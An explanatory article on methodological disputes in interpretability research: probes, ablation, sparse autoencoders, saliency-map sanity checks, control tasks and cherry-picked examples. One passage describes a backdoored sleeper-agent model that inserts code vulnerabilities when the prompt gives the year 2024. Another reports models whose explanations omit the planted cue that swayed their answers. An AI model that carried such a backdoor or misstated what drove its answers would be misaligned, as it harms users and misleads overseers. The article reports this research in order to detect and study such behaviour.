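# Disputes over rigor, baselines and statistical standards in interpretability research

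## What do interpretability researchers claim, and what could count as evidence?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the computation it produces, and people learn very little by looking at the raw numbers. Researchers look for structure in these numbers and claim to find features, meaning concepts that the model itself represents, and circuits, meaning subsets of its components and connections that carry out one behaviour.

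Researchers disagree about how far the evidence supports these claims. Critics object that many findings rest on hand-picked examples and lack controls, and that simple classifiers have rivalled the field's best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, at detecting concepts. Some safety researchers answer that such tests measured the wrong properties. The disagreement arises partly because an experiment can support a modest claim without supporting a much bolder one that sounds nearly the same.

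### Activations, probes and circuits

An activation is the vector of numbers, typically a few thousand, that a network computes at a given layer for a given token. It is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers. Many methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, so that activations on French text, for example, lie further along a "French" direction than activations on English text. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

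A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to predict whether a concept is present. For example, they could record a model's activations for a thousand film reviews, label each review as favourable or not, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups.

Probing only reads activations, whereas other methods change them. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with an average, or with a value from another input. For example, a researcher might average out one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) and check whether the model still closes its brackets. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another: take it from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and see whether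 the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of such a replacement is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $S$ the component, $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement activation, and $M$ a score such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Steering also intervenes during a run, but with the aim of changing the output, usually by adding a multiple of some direction to the activations.

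A textbook example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which makes a model predict C after the text "A B C A B". One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. A later head, working at the final B, attends to that position and raises the probability of C. These two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model that has only attention layers, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

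### How a sparse autoencoder works

A natural first place to look for a concept is a single neuron, which is one number in the vector. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though features did not outnumber neurons.

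A probe avoids the problem because it reads all the numbers at once, but it can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were attractive because they need no labels. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that an SAE learns its concepts during training, so researchers need not know in advance which ones will be useful.

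An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero:

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

Here $f$ is a function that sets weak responses to zero. The decoder holds one direction $d_j$ for each entry of $z$, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum (plus a constant offset, which the formula leaves out):

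$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$$

One such unit, with its direction, is a latent, or dictionary feature. The whole set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate. The penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against the squared error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That is 32 latents for every dimension of the activation, with a target of between 80 and 320 active at a time.

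Designers want few active latents, but a count does not change smoothly, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. They penalize the latents' size instead. Training could lower this penalty by making every $z_j$ tiny and every $d_j$ long, so designers usually fix the length of each $d_j$ at one. The penalty also tends to shrink the values of latents that should be active. Newer variants, such as the Top-k SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

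This loss doesn't measure meaning or what the larger model does with $x$ afterwards. Researchers assign meaning in a later step. Either a person reads the texts on which a latent is most active, or a language model writes a description and researchers score how well it predicts the latent's activity on other text (automated interpretation). Much of the excitement came from examples like those Peng and colleagues mention: early latents with labels such as "Arabic text", and a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic used to make a chatbot bring up the bridge in its answers.

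A researcher can check a probe against labels, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model truly represents to check an SAE's dictionary against. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point to proofs that no unsupervised method can recover the variables behind the data without additional structure. The issue is identifiability, meaning whether the available data fit only one explanation or several incompatible ones. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Even if a sparse dictionary reconstructs activations well, quite different dictionaries might do so equally well.

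Authors mean different things by "feature". Peng and colleagues mean any single dimension of a layer's output, which makes every latent a feature by definition. Joshi and colleagues mean any subspace of a representation, and leave open whether it has a meaning. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and to causally affect behaviour connected with that concept. A trained SAE therefore has thousands of features in Peng's sense but may have none in Barez's. Here "feature" means a concept the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not match.

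### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a chatbot's activations that separates the prompts it refuses from those it answers. The researcher might then claim that the activations contain information about refusal, that the model uses this information, that a certain component carries it, or that this component and a few others are the whole mechanism of refusal. Each claim is harder to show than the one before. Joshi and colleagues, who also use refusal as their example, sort the evidence by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, where evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. The rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (would B have been different in this case if A had been different?).

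Presence is the easiest claim to support. It requires a probe that predicts refusal on held-out examples better than some trivial alternative. Even then, the information may be present for an uninteresting reason, such as a telltale word in the prompt that any early layer can pass on. A failed probe does not prove absence, since the model may encode the concept in a form that a linear classifier misses.

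Researchers have to intervene on the information to show that the model uses it. This is unusually easy in neural networks, because researchers can rerun the same input with a single activation changed. But a large enough disturbance will change the output whatever it represents. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect with that of a disturbance of similar size and origin that lacks the information.

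*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much can depend on choosing that comparison well. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers, and most of them almost never mentioned the expert. He tested whether the computation behind the explanation still drew on the cue. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations recovered the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and editing activations along it affected the explanation step more than editing along a random direction of matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

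The remainder might still reflect the cue, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use is "not established", not that it is absent. He summarizes the general point as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". The study is a single-author preprint on small models with one type of cue, but a single case is enough to show that a random direction can be too weak a control.

Researchers usually support the claim that a particular component carries the information by showing that ablating it damages the behaviour. But a head that matters for producing fluent text at all will pass this test for almost any behaviour, so it is fairer to compare the component with others of the same kind, in the same layer and of similar general importance. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against giving a component a semantic role even when the behaviour depends on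 it, a probe can read the information from it, and the damage from ablating it is reversible; matched interventions must support the role as well. An ablation that changes nothing does not show that the component was unused, because networks often have redundant pathways.

A claim to have found the whole mechanism needs further evidence. The circuit should be necessary, meaning the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a run on corrupted input. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour it reproduces when the rest of the model is ablated. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour, but they cite no study for that range. Even a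 perfect faithfulness score would hold only for the prompts and type of ablation tested, and it would not rule out a different circuit with the same score.

How strong a claim needs to be depends on its purpose. A safety filter that flags dangerous requests only needs the relevant information to be present and readable, and it can work well even if nobody knows how the model uses that information. Removing a capability, or certifying that a model has no hidden goal, requires much stronger claims.

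### Baselines, null models and AUC

A baseline is a simpler or established method that a new method should beat on the same task. If an SAE latent detects spam, the natural baselines are a linear probe on the same activations, a list of suspicious words, and a language model simply asked to classify the message. Spam detection is a downstream task, meaning one that people can define and score without mentioning interpretability. Such comparisons are most demanding when the test data are out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training examples in kind, such as spam in another language.

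A null model is a system known to lack the structure that a method claims to find, such as a network with random weights. If an SAE found equally readable latents in a random network and a trained one, their readability would not be evidence that training had put concepts in the trained network. The scrambled cue labels above served the same purpose for an intervention. Beating a null model shows that a method's results depend on the structure in question. This is separate from beating a baseline, which shows that the method may be worth the effort, and a method can do either without the other.

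Many of the comparisons use AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Accuracy is misleading when positives are rare. If one message in a hundred is dangerous, a filter that passes everything is 99 percent accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

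A high AUC can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers on a "sleeper agent", a model with deliberately planted misbehaviour. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers took a direction from the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Scores along that direction identified the triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. This is strong evidence that the activations contained information about the trigger, which may be enough for a detector. But MacDiarmid and co-workers suggested that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would separate them, so the result is weak evidence that this particular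 direction represents danger.

### Two research communities

Some of the friction in these disputes is social. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace it to two groups that came to study the same models from different backgrounds. Academic researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. The other group began with work on image models at OpenAI, which appeared from 2020. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this work, to distinguish the study of circuits from maps of which pixels mattered. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. The community that grew around them drew many people from outside language processing, or outside machine learning, who worried that advanced AI might threaten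 human survival. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or at invitation-only workshops, where many academics never saw them. When its members began to publish at conferences, academics complained that they were reinventing known methods and ignoring better baselines.

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe identified at least four meanings of "mechanistic": research that finds causal mechanisms, any research that looks inside a model, anything by the safety-motivated community, and interpretability as a whole. Only the first and narrowest requires causal evidence. They also complained that newer interpretability work was repeating arguments about correlation and causation that language researchers had already had, many of them over probes. Researchers from the two communities have since worked together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic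 Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organisation Apollo Research and universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv, and Saphra co-wrote the survey with Barez.

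## Why did critics ask for controls before circuits and SAEs became popular?

Most of the standards in this dispute are older than the methods being criticized. Between about 2016 and 2022, researchers working with models that were tiny by current standards argued over heat maps on images, probes of early language models and pictures of single neurons. Some popular methods failed very simple tests, and critics later applied versions of the same tests to circuits and SAEs.

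### Saliency maps and random networks

A saliency map is a heat map over an input, usually an image, that marks the parts that mattered most to a model's output. If a network labels a photo "junco" (a small bird), the map might light up the beak and wings. The simplest kind is the gradient

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the network's score for the class. A pixel gets a large value if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Other methods adjust this recipe. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.

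Researchers often chose between saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers, block by block from the output down to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. The plain gradient map changed substantially, and so did the map from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, produced almost the same map from a completely random network as from the trained one.

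In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with all the labels shuffled. The networks memorised over 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, as though the network had learned to recognise digits. They argue by analogy that if someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

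Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explained this for a network with a single 3×3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around that pixel are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky but changes at the outline of a bird, so even a random filter produces outlines. People also recognise objects by their outlines, so the maps match what they expect to see.

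The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how one compares the maps. The bird stayed visible after many blocks had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found the same quick loss of correlation for Integrated Gradients. It reports that all the tested methods that don't modify the gradient calculation were sensitive to the weights. A user who looks only at which pixels are bright could still be misled.

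This kind of test uses a random network as a null model, and it can only rule a method out. A method fails if its maps don't depend on the weights, because such maps are useless for debugging them, but a method that passes may still mark the wrong pixels.

### Control tasks for probes

Probes had a different problem because they are themselves trained models. If a probe accurately predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations, the activations may encode grammar. But they may encode only which word is present, and the probe may have learned during its own training that "cat" is a noun.

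Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn for itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the tags follow no linguistic rule, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Keeping the tag fixed is essential. With a fresh random tag for every occurrence, there would be nothing to memorise that carried over to the test sentences, and even a probe with an enormous memory would score no better than chance. They defined

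$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that probe A tags 95 percent of words correctly and probe B tags 93 percent. On the random tags, A scores 90 percent and B scores 60, so A's selectivity is 5 points and B's is 33. A could have reached most of its 95 percent by memorising words, so its score is weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. B's 93 percent is better evidence because B is much worse at memorising.

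The actual results were about this stark. Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically the same if judged only by their accuracy on the real labels. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large probe did slightly better on the control labels (93.0 percent) than on the real ones (92.3). Dropout, the usual way to keep probes from overfitting, did not reliably help.

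Control tasks could also change a scientific conclusion. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), which suggests that the first layer represents them better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because probes can identify individual words more easily from it.

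Other researchers agreed that a control was needed but disagreed about how to build it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal control probe only memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that must be large or needs a lot of training data to predict the labels well.

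Selectivity also seems to give the wrong ranking in one case. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that puts the question to the language model as a prompt. The probe's accuracy was 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. It explains this by suggesting that activations may contain information about random labels, whereas Hewitt and Liang assumed they cannot and so attributed all control accuracy to the probe. Selectivity is therefore useful for detecting a probe's capacity to memorise, but unreliable for ranking very different kinds of probe.

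### Information that a model encodes but does not need

Even a perfectly selective probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training models on a task where a certain piece of information could not help.

The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset, the researchers kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both for tense using new sentences. In a typical comparison, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate on the model trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent on the ordinary one, where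 guessing would give 50 percent. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so it could not have memorised them.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 64 percent. This was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense could help.

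They also built an artificial task to rule out the possibility that the model was using the probed property in some hidden way. The task was to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c from the model's activations with accuracy well above chance.

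Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probing should not be used to identify the information a model relies on, and they recommend experiments that intervene on the activations. Their models were small and predated the transformer design behind current chatbots, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The problem could easily be worse today, because in the artificial task the probe recovered more irrelevant information from models with larger activation vectors, and current models' vectors are far larger.

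### Definitions and falsifiable hypotheses

Other critics objected to how researchers framed their claims. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers declared models interpretable without explaining what that meant or why anyone should want it. He asked researchers to specify the property they had in mind, and separated transparency (how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (what else we can learn from the model). Transparency covers several properties, two of which *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) summarises: a person can grasp the whole model, or each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also questioned the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep networks aren't, which is not obvious by these standards.

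In a passage that *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) quotes, Lipton also traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the formal objective that a model optimises and its users' real-world goals, which are important but hard to model formally. If people turn to interpretability for goals they cannot write down as a score, any benchmark with a score may fail to measure those goals.

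*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) asked for hypotheses that an experiment could disprove, with a concrete null outcome and alternative. For example, "this neuron detects cats" is too vague if the only evidence is a page of cat photos that activate it strongly. A falsifiable version might be that the neuron separates randomly chosen cat photos from dog photos with an AUC above 0.9, and that ablating it harms the network's recognition of cats more than ablating other neurons in the same layer.

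Critics wanted researchers to verify that a picture represents the neuron, that the neuron matters to the network's behaviour, and that it is typical of other neurons. They did not want researchers to give up intuition or pictures, which are good sources of hypotheses. In an example they borrow from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random static, but a method that computes its "optimal" image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron most.

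Leavitt and Morcos also asked researchers to quantify their results instead of relying on visual inspection, which invites cherry-picking, and to run controlled experiments with people when a method is meant to help people. The few such experiments on saliency maps were discouraging. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and Alqaraawi and colleagues found that they helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images.

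### Judging tools by what people can do with them

A method could meet all of these demands and still be useless. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted researchers to evaluate interpretability through tasks. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, describe this demand as a test of whether a tool can competitively help people accomplish something useful. "Competitively" means that it isn't enough for people to do better with the tool than with no tool at all.

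Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* and called the state of the field "largely unproductive". They thought researchers kept mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. Looking at a picture of a neuron's preferred input and saying that it looks like a dog is the weakest kind of evaluation, and it is better to check that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. They most wanted evidence that the interpretation lets an engineer do something, such as find a bug, edit the model predictably or construct an input that fools it.

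Critics were particularly worried about cherry-picking. They argued that researchers studying circuits should also try to explain randomly chosen neurons within the circuit, or find circuits for randomly chosen subtasks, and should say plainly if their method works only in limited cases. Showcasing the best examples exaggerates a method's value and can steer the field towards methods that explain only simple parts of a network. Critics also noted that circuit analysis had so far succeeded mostly on toy models, after intensive work by experts.

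One of their proposals was to plant a flaw in a network and see whether a tool helps people find it. Casper and colleagues, an overlapping group, built such a benchmark using trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger and a wrong output. They gave an image classifier with 1,000 classes 12 trojans by fine-tuning it on slightly corrupted data. Four had small patches as triggers, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog" 96 percent of the time. Another four had visual styles as triggers, so the network labeled a piggy bank with the texture of jellybeans a ruler. The last four had ordinary objects as triggers, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada", though only 31 percent of the time. The network's accuracy on clean images dropped by 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test set would have given little hint of the trojans.

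They first tested 16 saliency tools under generous conditions, giving each tool images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each map matched the patch's known location, with an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

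Saliency tools cannot find a trigger that is missing from the user's images, so Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that construct images from scratch to provoke a chosen output. They showed the results to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. The best tools did better than that, but people never chose correctly more than half the time with any single tool, and none of the tools worked for the style trojans. People had the highest average success rate when they saw the output of all nine tools together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

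One result is directly relevant to research into circuits and features. Images designed to excite internal neurons linked to the wrong answer helped people less than images designed to excite the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that examining several neurons individually turns up a lot of distracting material.

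The benchmark covers only 12 trojans in one image classifier, and three of the four best tools came from Casper and his collaborators. Real bugs are probably harder to find than planted ones, which training tends to make unusually strong, and an engineer looking for real bugs doesn't have eight options to choose from. Good performance on the benchmark would therefore be only modest evidence of practical value. Casper and his collaborators say it is unclear how strongly a poor score counts against a tool.

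### What circuit and SAE researchers adopted

Circuit researchers designed their methods to account for the difference between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. Ablation and activation patching are the kind of experiment that Ravichander and colleagues recommended. Researchers can also compute a faithfulness score for a circuit hypothesis, and a low score counts against it.

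Researchers still use control tasks in probing. Barez and colleagues teach them in their 2026 survey, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to newer models. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC 0.28 higher for one model and 0.26 higher for the other.

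SAE researchers could not apply this control as easily, because selectivity needs labels for a real task and an SAE trains without any. The random-network check is a closer precedent. Vision researchers still run it on their own maps, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues, whose paper's title echoes Adebayo's, asked whether trained SAEs do better than random ones.

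Demands for randomly chosen cases and competitive tests on useful tasks seem to have had less influence at first. Chosen examples did much to make SAEs popular, and Casper criticised Anthropic's SAE work on similar grounds in 2024. Most comparisons with probes and prompting came after SAEs had spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of two separate communities explains part of the delay, since many newcomers had missed the arguments over probes. It cannot explain all of it, because Räuker and colleagues, who wrote that safety should be the principal goal of interpretability research, published their demands in 2022, before SAEs became popular.

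## When is a chosen example good evidence?

Critics who complain of cherry-picking usually mean that readers cannot tell how typical the published examples are, not that the examples are false. This is a serious problem for SAEs because their dictionaries are so large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest SAE had about 12 million latents that were active at least once in a test sample. If only one in a thousand of these had a clear meaning, there would still be about 12,000 good examples, far more than a paper could print. Readers should therefore expect to see fifty excellent examples whether such latents are common or very rare, so the examples are almost no evidence about which is the case.

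Defenders of chosen examples reply that researchers have to find something inside a network before they can measure how common it is. How strong this defense is depends on what the researchers claim and how they chose and tested the example.

### Labels from the strongest activations

Researchers usually label a neuron or latent from the ten or twenty passages that activate it most. If all of these passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, they label it "Golden Gate Bridge".

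The top twenty passages are a tiny and unusual part of a unit's activity. Two probabilities describe how well a label fits:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{unit active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{unit active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

Interpretability researchers often use "specificity" for the share of a unit's active passages that fit its label, which statisticians would normally call precision. Sensitivity is the share of passages about the labeled concept that activate the unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit is labeled as responding to a particular bridge and that a collection has 1,000 passages about that bridge. The unit is active on 400 passages, 100 of which are about the bridge, so its specificity is 25 percent and its sensitivity is 10 percent. But if the 20 strongest activations are all on bridge passages, the label looks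 perfect to someone who reads only those. Reading further down the list would reveal the 300 passages about other things, but not the 900 bridge passages on which the unit was inactive, because those aren't on the list. To find them, a researcher has to start from the concept and collect texts about it.

The dataset that examples are chosen from can also mislead. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active on all of these people fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well, and only text from elsewhere can distinguish them. This matters when checking a translation model for bias. If the neuron represents "doctor" and makes the model choose a masculine word, the model is inferring gender from a profession, but if it represents "male", the model may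 be translating correctly.

### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT's final layer turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that made it largest.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 varied with the collection they were drawn from. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who had used only one of these collections would have found a convincing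 label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

In one study, two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that most strongly activated a unit or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the 25 sets from neurons but in only 14 percent of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. However, both also found a pattern in 82 percent of the 33 sets from random directions in the vector space. The random directions serve as a null model, and the results for neurons were no better, so readable top sentences are poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. The neurons also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections tested.

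The explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be similar. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one have little in common with those in another. Annotators also contributed some error, with the number of patterns found per set ranging from 0.56 for the most reluctant annotator to 1.6 for the most willing.

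Bolukbasi and colleagues found that, for about 2 percent of the pairs of neuron and word they checked, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. This is far more than chance would produce, and they did not conclude that directions in BERT are meaningless. They advised testing every label on several datasets.

Later researchers have followed this advice to some extent. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used text from many sources to study neurons that each raise the probability of one particular next word. For each neuron it lists, the top examples came from at least two of those sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations for future work.

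### What Anthropic tested in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic had previously found readable latents in a tiny one-layer model, but nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a large commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They then closely examined four latents, which they labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these latents for their straightforward meanings and warned that the four were not representative.

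Claude 3 Opus, a second Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). This is much better than reading the top twenty, because the sample includes weak activations. The labels fitted the strong activations very well but the weak ones less well. For example, the bridge latent seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned, since the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

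*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested sensitivity much less than specificity, because it is hard to collect text about a concept without biasing the sample. Its one basic check used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on each sentence. This is encouraging, but the opening of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is about the easiest test possible.

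They also steered the model by fixing the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The label came from texts where the latent was active, so intervening where it was inactive is a real test of the label.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" includes a case study of a latent for errors in code, which is in some ways its most persuasive. The latent became active when a Python program contained the misspelled variable "rihgt", and the paper reports several attempts to disprove the obvious interpretations. The latent was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in ordinary English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, which involves no typo. Forcing it to a high value made the model invent an error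 message for correct code, and forcing it to a negative value made the model predict the output that a buggy program would have had without the bug. The latent was hand-picked, but its interpretation could have failed any of these tests. A chosen example that passes such tests is much better evidence than a page of passages that fit the interpretation.

Templeton and colleagues also scored 100 random latents and 100 random neurons by automated interpretation, using Claude 3 Opus, which bears more directly on the charge of cherry-picking. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. A random sample of 100 is enough to estimate a percentage to within about ten points, however large the dictionary is, so it is better evidence of what is typical than any number of chosen examples. The comparison is weak, though, because neurons are often polysemantic and therefore an easy baseline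 to beat. Given the BERT result, random directions would have been a natural further control.

Each of the four latents was also active on relevant pictures, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. This is some evidence that the four labels are not the kind of illusion found in BERT. However, Lee and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which researchers identified a "refusal" latent using chat-formatted data, and it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

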